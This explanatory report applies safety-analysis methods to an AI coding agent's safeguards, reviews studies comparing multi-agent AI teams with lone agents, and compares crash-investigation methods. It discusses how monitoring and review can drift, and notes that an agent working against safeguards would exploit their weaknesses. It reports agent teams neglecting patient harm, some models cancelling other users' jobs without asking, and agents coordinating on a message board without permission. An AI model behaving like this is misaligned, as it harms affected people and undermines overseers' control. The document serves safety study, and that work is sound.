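Every aspect must come from a function in the model. For example, an analyst who lists "review rules" as a control must add a function that produces those rules, and that function needs its own inputs and resources. To keep the model from growing forever, the analyst treats some functions as background functions, which stay constant during the activity. Foreground functions are those whose variation matters to the analysis.

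Analysts then describe how each output varies in timing (too early, on time, too late or never) and in precision (precise, acceptable or imprecise). An acceptable output is one the next function can use after some adjustment. Suppose the water has cooled slightly, the cook fills the cup to just below the line, and the wait is two minutes instead of three. Any one of these variations would still give edible noodles, but all three together may leave them hard. Variations can also cancel out, for example if the cook notices the cool water and waits longer.

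Hollnagel calls this harmful or helpful build-up "functional resonance", after the way small, well-timed pushes make a swing go higher. The comparison is loose, because an engineer can calculate a swing's resonant frequency, while FRAM is mainly qualitative. FRAM helps analysts see which variations could reinforce each other, but not how much variation is too much.

### Six linked functions

Carlucci and colleagues modelled the use of the coding agent with four foreground functions and two background functions. The foreground functions are:

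- *To develop software using an AI agent.* A developer describes a task, approves some of the agent's actions along the way and submits the finished change.
- *To generate and execute code changes.* The agent writes and runs code, and explains what it has done.
- *To integrate changes into the codebase.* Automated tests, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer check each change before it joins the company's code.
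- *To monitor and oversee agent activity.* Automated monitors and human analysts examine records of the agent's sessions and produce risk scores.

The background functions are:

- *To provide development infrastructure and compute.* Engineers supply computing power, access to files and networks, and logging tools.
- *To set and maintain policies, permissions and constraints.* Managers and safety staff decide what the agent may do, what reviewers must check and what triggers an alert.

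The agent starts when the developer describes a task. It returns code and an explanation to the developer, who submits both for review. Once the code is integrated, it becomes part of the existing code that the agent reads before its next task. The monitoring function receives the session records and sends a risk score to the reviewers. Because monitoring happens after a session ends, the score may arrive after the reviewers have made their decision.

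The policy function is coupled to all four foreground functions. It supplies the developer's coding standards, the agent's instructions and permissions, the review rules and the alert thresholds. The company's safeguards are less independent than they appear, because they all depend on the same function.

### A year of sensible changes

The first of the study's four patterns, "correlated control drift", starts with the policy function. A hypothetical year at the company shows how it could develop.

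In January the agent has only the permissions that a typical task requires. A developer whose task involves another internal system asks for an exception, and the safety team reasonably grants it. By summer there are dozens of exceptions. Many remain from tasks that ended months ago because nobody is responsible for withdrawing them.

In March the analysts delete a monitoring rule that has set off hundreds of alerts without revealing a real problem. In May the company switches the agent to a more capable model but keeps the instructions written for the old one. Developers have now seen the agent succeed many times, so they barely check its actions before approving them.

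One person must approve each change, and this rule stays the same all year while the number of changes triples. Reviewers with a combined 50 hours a week can spend 30 minutes on each change if they receive 100 a week, but only 10 minutes if they receive 300.

Nobody has broken a rule. The changes all reduce protection because they respond to the same pressures: staff want to work faster, false alerts wear them out, and the agent has earned their trust. Few pressures act in the opposite direction. For example, developers complain the same day if they lack a permission but rarely report having one they don't need.

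Even small declines add up quickly. Suppose a dangerous change causes harm only if it gets past four safeguards: the agent's permissions, the developer, the reviewers and the monitoring. The following figures are invented and assume the safeguards miss changes independently of each other.

| | At January's rate | At December's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous changes per year | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share that each safeguard misses | 20% | 30% |
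| Share that gets past all four | 0.16% | 0.81% |
| Number that get past all four | 1.6 | 24 |

Fifteen times as many dangerous changes now get through, but a manager who examined only one safeguard might not worry, because each still catches 70% of dangerous changes, down from 80%. Like the signs, cones and patrol car at a closed freeway, the safeguards may not be independent. If all four missed exactly the same 30%, 900 dangerous changes would get through.

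Carlucci and colleagues' published model omits reviewers' time as a resource on the grounds that it is always available, but this pattern gets worse because reviewers run short of time. They did move the policy function to the foreground for this pattern, as Hollnagel advises when a background function can vary. But they gave it only outputs, so the pressures that change the policies appear in their text and not in their model. Adding inputs such as requests for exceptions and reports of near misses would let an analyst compare how often each arrives. The analyst might find that requests come every day and near-miss reports once a quarter.

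The other three patterns involve the same functions. When the company upgrades the model, the agent's behaviour can change suddenly while the monitoring remains calibrated to the old model. As the agent writes more of the code, tests and documentation, its mistakes can become part of the standard that reviewers use to judge its later work. This is a feedback loop, like the one in which a hospital retrains a sepsis model on data from patients it helped to save. Reviewers who read the agent's explanation along with its code may check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

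Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking figures that would reveal a gradual decline, such as the number and age of permission exceptions, the number of changes relative to reviewers' capacity, the quality of sampled reviews, and the time from an alert to an intervention. They suggest that companies publish only summaries and give the details to an auditor in confidence. These figures would be more useful against drift than another description of the safeguards, because every safeguard in the invented company still exists in December.

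### Signs of drift in real use

Carlucci and colleagues had no internal data from any developer, so they could not check whether safeguards drift in this way. Published figures from Anthropic offer some evidence about parts of the pattern.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

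Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but now step in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. The rise in interruptions is a good reason not to treat every skipped approval as neglect, but it is weaker evidence that users would notice a security problem. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

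Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same period, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People may have intervened less because they had less to correct, because they were paying less attention, or both, and the averages are consistent with each of these explanations.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives more direct evidence that reviewers are overloaded. It reports that the amount of code per engineer at the company tripled in a year and that review became a bottleneck, with only 16% of proposed changes receiving substantive comments. That share rose to 54% after Anthropic introduced an AI reviewer, although a person still has to approve each change. Agents' work is growing outside Anthropic too. The company also reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site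 GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

The 16% figure fits the pattern, but Anthropic's response does not, because the company noticed that review was thin and strengthened it. It is hard to judge how much stronger review became, because Anthropic sells the AI reviewer and the number of comments does not measure how many serious faults it catches. Carlucci and colleagues also warn that an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the agent whose code it checks.

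There is evidence that review comes under strain and that people approve fewer individual actions, but not that several safeguards at one company weaken together. Testing whether they do would require the kind of fieldwork FRAM is meant for. Carlucci and colleagues relied on documents, so they modelled work as imagined. Hollnagel recommends interviewing people who do the job, preferably where they work, and asking about ordinary days rather than accidents. At a software company, an analyst could ask reviewers what they do when 20 changes are waiting, and ask the safety team when it last withdrew a permission.

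### Checking the plan on paper

Drift is easier to stop if somebody is responsible for keeping the policies up to date. Carlucci and colleagues used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to look for that person. *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (Fleming, 2015) introduced the method for projects that have no detailed design yet, only a "concept of operations", which is a plain-language description of what a system is for, who will run it and how.

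Fleming and Leveson (2015), in *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*, demonstrate it on a plan for air traffic in the United States. The analyst goes through the text and decides whether each person or device it describes is a controller, an actuator that carries out commands, a sensor that provides feedback, or the process under control. The analyst assembles these into a control structure and makes three checks:

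- *Responsibilities.* Someone must be responsible for preventing each hazard, and no other goal may conflict with that duty.
- *Completeness.* Each controller needs a goal, a way to act and feedback.
- *Coordination.* Controllers that affect the same process must not give it conflicting commands.

The first check revealed a conflict in the air traffic plan. Controllers had to keep aircraft apart and keep each one on its agreed path, but directing a stray aircraft back to its path could send it towards another. Fleming and Leveson therefore added a requirement that separation takes priority. An earlier conventional analysis of the same plan had listed a controller's mistake as a hazard and given its cause as "human error", from which the designers could learn very little.

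AI developers do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the companies' documents and the relevant laws. It contained 15 controllers and 21 control relationships, and they found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in it. Most of the problems in monitoring and enforcement concerned whether a safeguard was fast or extensive enough. At the level of policy and management, whole elements were missing in three main ways.

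First, four tasks had no named person or team: maintaining the policy on what the agent may access, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents to the regulator. California law requires developers to assess catastrophic risk and report incidents.

Four safeguards also had something to enforce their rules but nobody to write and update those rules. Reviewers check one change at a time, so they would not notice that many small changes had loosened the rules. This is the closest link between the STECA results and the drift pattern.

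The last finding was that a named safety officer could allow staff to use a model before its full audit, but nobody had a matching power to restrict its use. This is questionable, because in the researchers' own table of control relationships the same officer can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The gap seems to be only that the documents do not name anyone who can pause a model already in use.

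Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may have assigned a task without announcing it, so a gap in the documents does not always mean a gap in the company. Combining several companies' documents can also hide gaps. If one company names the owner of a policy and another does not, the combined plan still names an owner.

In a second pass, Carlucci and colleagues compared the plan's requirements with outside research, press investigations and whistleblowers' accounts. They classed each requirement as supported, violated or unknown, and treat every unknown as something developers should disclose. They do not report how many requirements fell into each class.

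### What each method added

For STPA, Carlucci and colleagues drew a control structure with three controllers: the safety team, the software engineer and the agent, which itself controls the code. In one unsafe control action they identified, the safety team orders a stop only after the agent has produced something harmful. The team may have noticed the problem but taken too long to get a decision, or the warning may have been waiting in a queue.

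| Method | What the analysts examined | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| STECA | The published plan | Nobody is named to keep certain policies up to date |
| STPA | Commands and feedback | A correct order to stop the agent can come too late |
| FRAM | Variation in everyday work | Several safeguards can weaken together while each still operates |

The methods overlap more than the table suggests. The STPA results also include people who trust the agent too much because of its past success, and people who stop reacting to warnings because earlier ones proved harmless. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) also uses STPA and includes controls that become inadequate over time among the causes. An analyst can therefore use STPA to find gradual decline in a single safeguard. Here, FRAM added the link between the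 safeguards. The policy function acts as a shared cause, like the suspected system failure that stopped Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan, but its effect takes months.

Carlucci and colleagues suggest using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM. STECA shows what the plan leaves out, so the analysts know where their STPA control structure rests on assumptions. They then use STPA to identify the hazards and FRAM to work out how everyday variation could lead to them. The sequence also follows a system's development, from a plan to a design to daily work.

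The researchers have not tested this order. They ran the three analyses in parallel for practical reasons and recommend that future studies compare different sequences. The proposed order makes most sense for a system that does not exist yet. A company that already uses a coding agent could begin with FRAM interviews, because they might reveal that reviewers skim most changes, which would alter the control structure the company draws for STPA.

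### Judgement, language models and a variable machine

All three methods depend on the analysts' judgement about where the system ends, which activities count as functions and which variations matter. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts would reach different results from the same documents. They make some of their own choices visible by reporting two FRAM patterns that they discarded. One was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other amounted to ordinary software quality management. They did not rank the remaining hazards by likelihood or severity because they lacked the data.

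Carlucci and colleagues used language models in each analysis. For STPA, one model generated about 250 scenarios and a separate instance sorted them into 35 general types. For FRAM, a model helped identify couplings and suggested candidate patterns. The researchers reviewed the material themselves, but reviewers notice a bad entry more easily than a missing one. The researchers acknowledge that using the models could have skewed which scenarios they considered, and they describe the results as candidates, not a complete list.

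The coding agent also does not fit FRAM's usual assumptions about variation. By default, analysts treat machines as stable, people as varying often and widely, and organisations as varying slowly but widely. A coding agent can respond to similar requests with very different code, and it works much faster than a person. Treating it as stable would leave one of the main sources of variation out of the model. Carlucci and colleagues therefore treated the agent as highly variable, which Hollnagel's guide allows because the default applies only when there is no reason to believe otherwise. They also suggest that FRAM may need a formal extension for functions that are neither human nor traditional technology.

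FRAM also assumes that variation comes from people and machines doing their best under imperfect conditions, and that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards. This assumption is harder to adjust. None of the four patterns requires an agent that is trying to defeat the safeguards. If an agent were, its behaviour would vary with the safeguards' weaknesses, and a FRAM model of ordinary work could seriously understate the danger. Some developers examine that possibility separately by instructing an agent to work against the safeguards in a controlled test and checking whether the monitoring detects it.

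## Teams of AI agents: comparing the group with the individual

Companies increasingly give a programming job to several AI agents instead of one. A manager agent splits the job into parts and hands them to coder agents, which work at the same time. Researchers can measure emergent behaviour in such a team directly by giving the same task to one agent and to a team of copies of the same model, then comparing the results. Nobody could run this experiment on people, because people can't be copied. If the single agent does well and the team does badly, the cause must lie in how the agents divide the work, what they tell each other and what each leaves to the others, since the model is the same in both cases.

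### What has to stay the same

A team usually makes many more calls to the model than one agent does, and this difference in computing is the easiest one to overlook. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audits nine studies of accuracy for this problem. In one of them, accuracy was 67.0% for a model that answered once, 71.5% for five agents that debated, and 74.7% for a majority vote over five separate answers from the lone model. Across the audited studies, teams beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the lone model could answer several times.

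Sajjadi Mohammadabadi concludes from this that researchers can credit a gain to interaction only if they give the lone agent at least as much computing as the team, but can show that interaction brought no gain if a lone agent does as well with no more computing. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and several kinds of team the same limit on reasoning text for questions that require combining several facts. The lone agent matched or beat every team at every limit except the smallest.

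A coder agent may also overlook a hazard because only the manager agent received the full brief describing it. This is still an effect of the team's design, but the remedy is to give the coder the full brief.

Differences in instructions can offset the effect of adding an agent and so hide it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, sent harmful requests to a model directly and through a planning agent. One model complied with 43.3% of them either way. But rewording the requests raised compliance by 21 percentage points, and the planner lowered it by 23, mostly by refusing.

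The strictest control is to keep every individual prompt and change only the grouping. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes such a test with 24 groups of nine agents, in which each prompt contained a random number. In one condition all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in the other they saw nine different ones. The agents made almost the same number of requests for the main resource in both conditions, 160 and 158 out of 216, but with mixed numbers the requests were spread so that nine groups completed all their jobs. Because the full set of prompts was identical in both conditions, only the grouping can explain this difference.

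### Safety against cost

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared lone agents with teams on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with an ethical one. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams served the business goals better and the ethical goals worse. In the ten consulting tasks, lone agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a seven-point scale. Some of that gap came from lone agents refusing the job more often, but 2.27 points remained without refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also preferred the lone agents' proposals on ethics.

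In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied the same tasks to find out why. For the two software tasks, their basic team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divided the work into eight modules, and the coders could not message each other.

In one task, the agents wrote a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program can do both on the test set. The set has 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program must treat at least 27 to reach 95%, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. Within the budget it can treat only 14 patients, which is at most half of the sepsis cases. The safety score is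 the share of sepsis cases that the program catches.

The other task was a news recommender that should attract many views while recommending little misinformation, although the most viewed articles were mostly false. Its safety score is the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models. The table shows how many percentage points the basic team's average safety score fell below the lone agent's.

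| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. The gap on the consulting tasks was clear for Opus 4.1, present for Opus 4.7, and smaller for the rest.

A low safety score here means that the program put lower costs ahead of patients, and a program could get a perfect score by treating everyone. Srinivasan and colleagues use the lone agent's compromise as the standard because it reflects what an agent that sees the whole problem would choose. This standard is reasonable for detecting a change in behaviour, but it does not establish that the lone agent's compromise is right.

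### Diffusion of responsibility

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané described how people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, because each can leave it to someone else. They called this diffusion of responsibility. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports a related loss of independent reasoning in language models, even in tests where agents exchange no live messages.

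Srinivasan and colleagues looked for the effect in their transcripts. Another language model read each run and recorded whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, whether any saw it harm patients, and whether any then tried to fix it. An agent that saw the harm could instead pass the job to someone else, argue that no repair was necessary, or ignore the problem. With Mythos Preview, teams on the sepsis task tested the program less often than lone agents did, found harm less often, and were less likely to fix what they found.

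The researchers then checked how much of the safety gap these behaviours could account for. Averaged over all five models, the gap on the sepsis task was 24 points. It fell to 18 points among runs that were alike in whether anyone had tested the program, to 17 among those also alike in whether anyone had found harm, and to 4 among those also alike in whether anyone had tried a repair. The three behaviours therefore account for 84% of the gap.

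This evidence is good but has some weaknesses. The researchers did not assign agents to test or repair, so they cannot show that these behaviours caused the better scores. The model reading the transcripts also had each run's final result, although it had to quote evidence for every judgement. The explanation mostly fails on the news task, where the same calculation reduced the gap only from 12 points to 10. Agents in the basic team noticed harm in only about 7% of those runs, so they seldom had a known problem to neglect.

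### Chat, critique and a named safety lead

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. One was a group chat where all nine agents could discuss their modules. Another was review, in which another coder, a dedicated reviewer or the manager had to approve each piece of work, sometimes with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. In other tests, the manager appointed one coder as safety lead, in charge of the finished system's safety and allowed to change any file, or gave every coder a safety document describing what the whole system had to achieve.

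The table shows the average gain in safety score over the basic team, in percentage points. The last row shows the gain from using one agent instead of a team.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The combination worked most reliably. A safety lead alone was effective on the sepsis task but made almost no difference on the news task. On the sepsis task, the chat helped Mythos Preview a great deal but did not help Opus 4.6. None of the review arrangements reliably closed the gap.

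Chat and review probably failed because they gave agents more chances to notice a problem without deciding which agent had to fix it. Shen and colleagues saw reviewers run the existing tests and approve the work. In one run, an agent that had written a balanced ranking program approved another agent's plan that maximised misinformation. Telling every coder that it was responsible for safety did not work reliably either, which suggests that one agent needs both the responsibility and the power to act on it.

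The document barely changed how often agents tested the program or found harm. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it instead made each coder more cautious in its own module. The two remedies may have been stronger together because they worked in different ways.

Nobody in the basic team was responsible for the safety of the finished program. An analyst could have found this missing role by using STECA to check the team's written plan.

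### Three careless checks and one careful one

A team of agents can catch fewer errors than one of its members would alone. In an invented example, an agent that knows nobody else will check its work finds a given error with probability 0.9. In a team of three, each agent relies on the others and checks less carefully, so each finds the error with probability 0.5. If they check independently, all three miss it with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The team therefore catches it with probability 0.875, slightly less than the lone agent's 0.9.

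Assuming that the agents err independently overstates how many errors the team catches. Suppose that no copy of the model can detect 10% of errors. To catch half of all errors, each agent must then catch 0.5 / 0.9, or 55.6%, of the detectable ones. If their misses are otherwise independent, all three agents miss a detectable error with probability 0.444³, or about 0.088, so the team catches 0.9 × (1 − 0.088), or 82.1%, of all errors. The undetectable share could be larger if the agents all take the same shortcut, such as not running the whole program.

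| Errors that all three are bound to miss | Caught by each agent | Caught by the team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 87.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 82.1% |
| 30% | 50% | 68.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

More agents cannot solve this problem. With 10% of errors invisible to all, even a hundred copies will catch no more than 90%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well models read their teammates in the card game Hanabi. Some teammates were harder to read than others, and this alone predicted that models would be wrong together 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as if their errors were independent. Mixing different models removes only part of the overlap, since a hard case is hard for all of them. Communication between agents can increase the overlap.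 In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), agents that debated or worked in a chain in many cases failed together more often than agents that answered separately.

### One agent per user, or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people and compete for something those people share, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues' agents worked for the same employer. It compared a single coordinator agent that served all the users with a team in which each user had their own agent. The tests used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. Each request was easy enough for one agent to handle, so failures would mostly reflect poor coordination.

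| Setting | What the users share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research group | An overnight computing allowance | Coordinator 64% of the best possible value, team 30% |
| Software release | Test machines and a deadline | Coordinator 92% of the best possible value, team 81% |
| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | Coordinator 84% of patients handled successfully, team 71% |
| Personal assistants | A group order or booking | Coordinator met a user's special request about twice as often |

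The percentages are for Claude Opus 5 and a team whose agents could message each other. In the clinic, success meant booking an urgent patient in time and rebooking the patient who lost their slot.

The teams failed in different ways. In the research group, a smaller share of agents took part as the team grew. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents did something in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of 16. As with the taxi fleet in San Francisco, a small trial would have missed much of the problem, although the larger teams also had different tasks. Some OpenAI and Alibaba models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run.

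The personal assistants usually sent each other the right information, but too late. The agent that placed the order had been sent the special request in at least 94% of the completed runs, but had the message in view in only 47% to 67% of them. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of runs that had previously failed, compared with 46% when those runs were repeated without the block.

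The coordinator had more information than the team agents, because it saw every request and each of them at first saw only one. But missing information did not fully explain the teams' failures in the clinic. In some clinic scenarios, the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. For 80% of the patients whom Opus 5 teams failed in those scenarios, some agent had all the facts by the end, and the agent handling the case had them 57% of the time. Opus 5 teams also did better without a message channel (81%) than with one (70%), though the teams without one still shared patient notes and the calendar.

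Better instructions reversed the clinic result. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents not to put off urgent patients, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending a call. The Opus 5 team then succeeded with 95% of patients, above the coordinator's 84%. This shows that the original gap was avoidable, but not that a team is better, because the coordinator did not get the same instructions.

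Adding an agent to direct the others helped the research group at every team size. But among the personal assistants, letting only one lead agent place the order did no better than repeating the run. Users also may not want to give one agent access to all their affairs, which can rule out a coordinator.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

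*Miscoordination* occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to work together. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. The rules differ on which side drivers should pull over to for an emergency vehicle. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

*Conflict* occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. The term applies whenever at least one agent could have done better without making another worse off. In a test that Hammond and colleagues cite, language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a pollution limit, and even the best models exhausted the resource in nearly half of the runs.

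*Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want and that usually harms others. After German petrol stations adopted pricing software, margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations, which suggests that the programs had learned not to undercut each other.

*Aligning AI Teams* mainly studies miscoordination, since all the agents worked towards the same two goals. The fit is imperfect because those goals could not both be met, so there was no single best result for the agents to miss. *Worse Together* belongs mostly under conflict because its users wanted different things, but an unread message or an idle agent would do just as much damage in a team with one goal. A low total value also does not prove conflict in the strict sense, because raising the total may require one user to give something up. Neither experiment tested for collusion, which would require a setting where the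 agents are supposed to compete.

### Teams that did no worse

Several results from 2026 show little or no gap between teams and single agents. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two OpenAI models, although one already scored low on ethics when working alone and the other had trouble following the team's procedures. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap almost vanished on the consulting and sepsis tasks but stayed the same on the news task. However, Srinivasan and colleagues found large gaps on a sepsis task with the later Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The two studies organised their teams differently, so this does not prove that newer models became worse, but it is a reason not to assume that the problem will disappear as models improve.

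In Liu and colleagues' tests, two of four models complied with fewer harmful requests when the requests came through a planner. On the sepsis task, teams with both a safety lead and a safety document scored higher on average than lone agents. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports that discussing a question made groups of three different models more accurate than averaging their first answers would have. It warns developers not to expect this from three copies of one model. Whether a team is more or less safe than a single agent therefore depends on the model, the task and the assignment of roles.

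### From simulated tasks to real ones

The researchers built their tasks to bring out a conflict that may be rare in real work, and their agents had no person to ask. The best reason for caution is that Mythos Preview's gap is 59 points on one simulated task and 3 on another, so neither figure can predict the gap in a real company. The mechanisms are more likely to carry over than the numbers, because real teams also divide work into modules and send messages that arrive late.

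Reports from outside such experiments are suggestive. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, relays the journalist Ezra Klein's remark that agents at OpenAI set up a message board without permission and posted hundreds of thousands of messages, but never asked a human whether they should be coordinating there. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes agents that developed their own conventions over four days, using words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to manage shared infrastructure, and applied them unevenly. Neither account includes a lone agent in the same situation, so we can't conclude that the group caused the behaviour. But short experiments can miss such developments, because a team that starts afresh for each run has little time to develop customs, and its safeguards have little time to drift.

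Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well simulations match deployment. A company can start by giving its own past tasks to a single agent and to the team it plans to use, with the real tools and permissions. It will need many runs, because safety scores on the sepsis task typically varied by about 27 points from run to run. With 30 runs of each arrangement, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points either way, so the gaps of 1 and 5 points for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1 could easily be chance. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs, which is expensive for large teams. Running 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once with a team of Opus 5 agents means processing about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

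## What happens when several methods analyse the same system

Researchers can compare hazard analysis methods by applying several to the same system and recording what analysts find with each. These comparisons provide much of the evidence that systems methods such as STPA reveal hazards that older methods miss. Some researchers count the hazards found, while others rely on experts' opinions of the methods.

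### Eight accounts of the Tempe crash

In 2018 the British government funded a trial of more thorough road crash investigations, led by the RAC Foundation, a transport research charity. The foundation needed a method for its investigators. Stanton (2019), in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, applied eight candidates to the Tempe crash. They included fault tree analysis, FRAM, and CAST, the version of STPA for past accidents. The other five were:

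- *AcciMap:* the analyst places decisions and events on levels from government down to equipment and draws arrows from causes to effects.
- *Bow-tie:* a dangerous event stands in the middle, with threats on the left, consequences on the right and protective barriers in between.
- *Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST):* the analyst draws networks of tasks, information and people, and marks the points that did not work.
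- *Human Factors Analysis and Classification Scheme (HFACS):* the analyst sorts failures into fixed categories, from unsafe acts up to organisational influences.
- *Sequential Timed Event Plotting (STEP):* a timeline has one row for each person or device.

Stanton and two other human factors experts then rated each method on how many of six levels it covers, from equipment to government, and how many of seven principles of accident causation it can represent. The principles, from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, include multiple causes, poor feedback between levels and gradual migration from safe to unsafe operation. The experts also rated methodological qualities, such as complexity and evidence of reliability, and practical ones, such as ease of use and training time. The table combines some of these ratings with counts from the journal version of the study, *Models and methods for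 collision analysis*.

| Method | Levels (of 6) | Principles (of 7) | Ease of use | Evidence of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 6 | 6 | High | Medium |
| Bow-tie | 3 | 4 | Medium | No rating |
| EAST | 5 | 5 | Medium | No rating |
| Fault tree | 4 | 5 | Medium | High |
| FRAM | 4 | 3 | Low | No rating |
| HFACS | 4 | 5 | High | Medium |
| CAST | 6 | 5 | Low | No rating |
| STEP | 4 | 5 | High | No rating |

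AcciMap did best overall, and Stanton recommended it. Stanton concedes that its high score on Rasmussen's principles is no surprise, because Rasmussen invented AcciMap. Some other scores are hard to explain. Fault trees got credit for more of the principles than FRAM, although Stanton writes that fault trees do not adequately show interactions between components and that FRAM considers them. No method got credit for representing gradual migration towards danger, yet Carlucci and colleagues later used FRAM for that in their study of a coding agent. The practical ratings also suit the foundation's purpose. Quick training matters more to a police force that investigates many crashes than to a company searching a new design for hazards.

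The eight analyses produced very different kinds of result.

| Method | What the analysis of the crash produced |
|---|---|
| AcciMap | 19 actors, 39 decisions, actions and events, and 21 recommendations |
| Bow-tie | Six threats, with the defences that did not stop them |
| EAST | Problems in 9 of 16 tasks, 8 of 26 items of information, and 5 of 19 people and objects |
| Fault tree | Three branches that had to coincide: where Herzberg crossed, the disabled braking and the operator's late reaction |
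| FRAM | 7 of 13 functions that did not work as safe operation required |
| HFACS | 12 failures in four categories |
| CAST | Control flaws at every level, from international standards to the car |
| STEP | A timeline from 9:14 p.m. to 9:59 p.m. |

Stanton drew up 21 recommendations, all from the AcciMap, so the study can't show which method leads to the best ones. The recommendations include new standards for automated vehicles, compulsory permits for road tests, better street lighting, two drivers per car and phones in the glovebox.

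All eight analyses include the distracted operator and the disabled Volvo braking. The AcciMap and CAST analyses add the lack of standards and regulation. None of the eight includes the one-second pause in braking or the loss of an object's position history. Those details appear in the NTSB's final report, whereas Stanton worked from press coverage and the board's short preliminary report. The analyses also treat the road as unlit, although it had street lighting. The CAST analysis attributes the crash mainly to poor control rather than poor feedback, but the NTSB later found that Uber's managers seldom watched the video of their operators. A method helps an investigator organise facts and notice gaps, but the facts must come from logs, interviews and tests.

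One recommendation was to leave the car's built-in safety systems on. Uber could not have done this safely without first resolving the conflict between Volvo's braking system and its own, so analysts need to check whether their recommendations would create new interactions.

### The barrier that nobody had built

The bow-tie scored worst on system levels, and a separate study of the same crash found a reason. In *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*, Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023) drew a bow-tie from the NTSB's final report, with "pedestrian in the path" of the car at the centre. The barriers included object classification, path prediction, the alert to the operator, the operator's reaction and emergency braking. They noted beside each barrier what had weakened it and who was responsible for it.

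They then went through 17 findings in the accident report. They classed 11 as causes of the crash, one as a possible cause and five as irrelevant. Six of the 11 causes concerned Uber, one the operator and one Herzberg. The other three were gaps in regulation and state law, and none of these appeared in the bow-tie. The diagram also omitted pressure from company directors to deliver a working car.

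The method leaves these out because the analyst draws the barriers that exist and asks how each could fail. Arizona had no regulator checking Uber's safety assessment, so there was no barrier to draw. An analyst who draws a control structure for STPA has to ask who controls the company, so a missing regulator is easy to see as an empty box at the top of the diagram.

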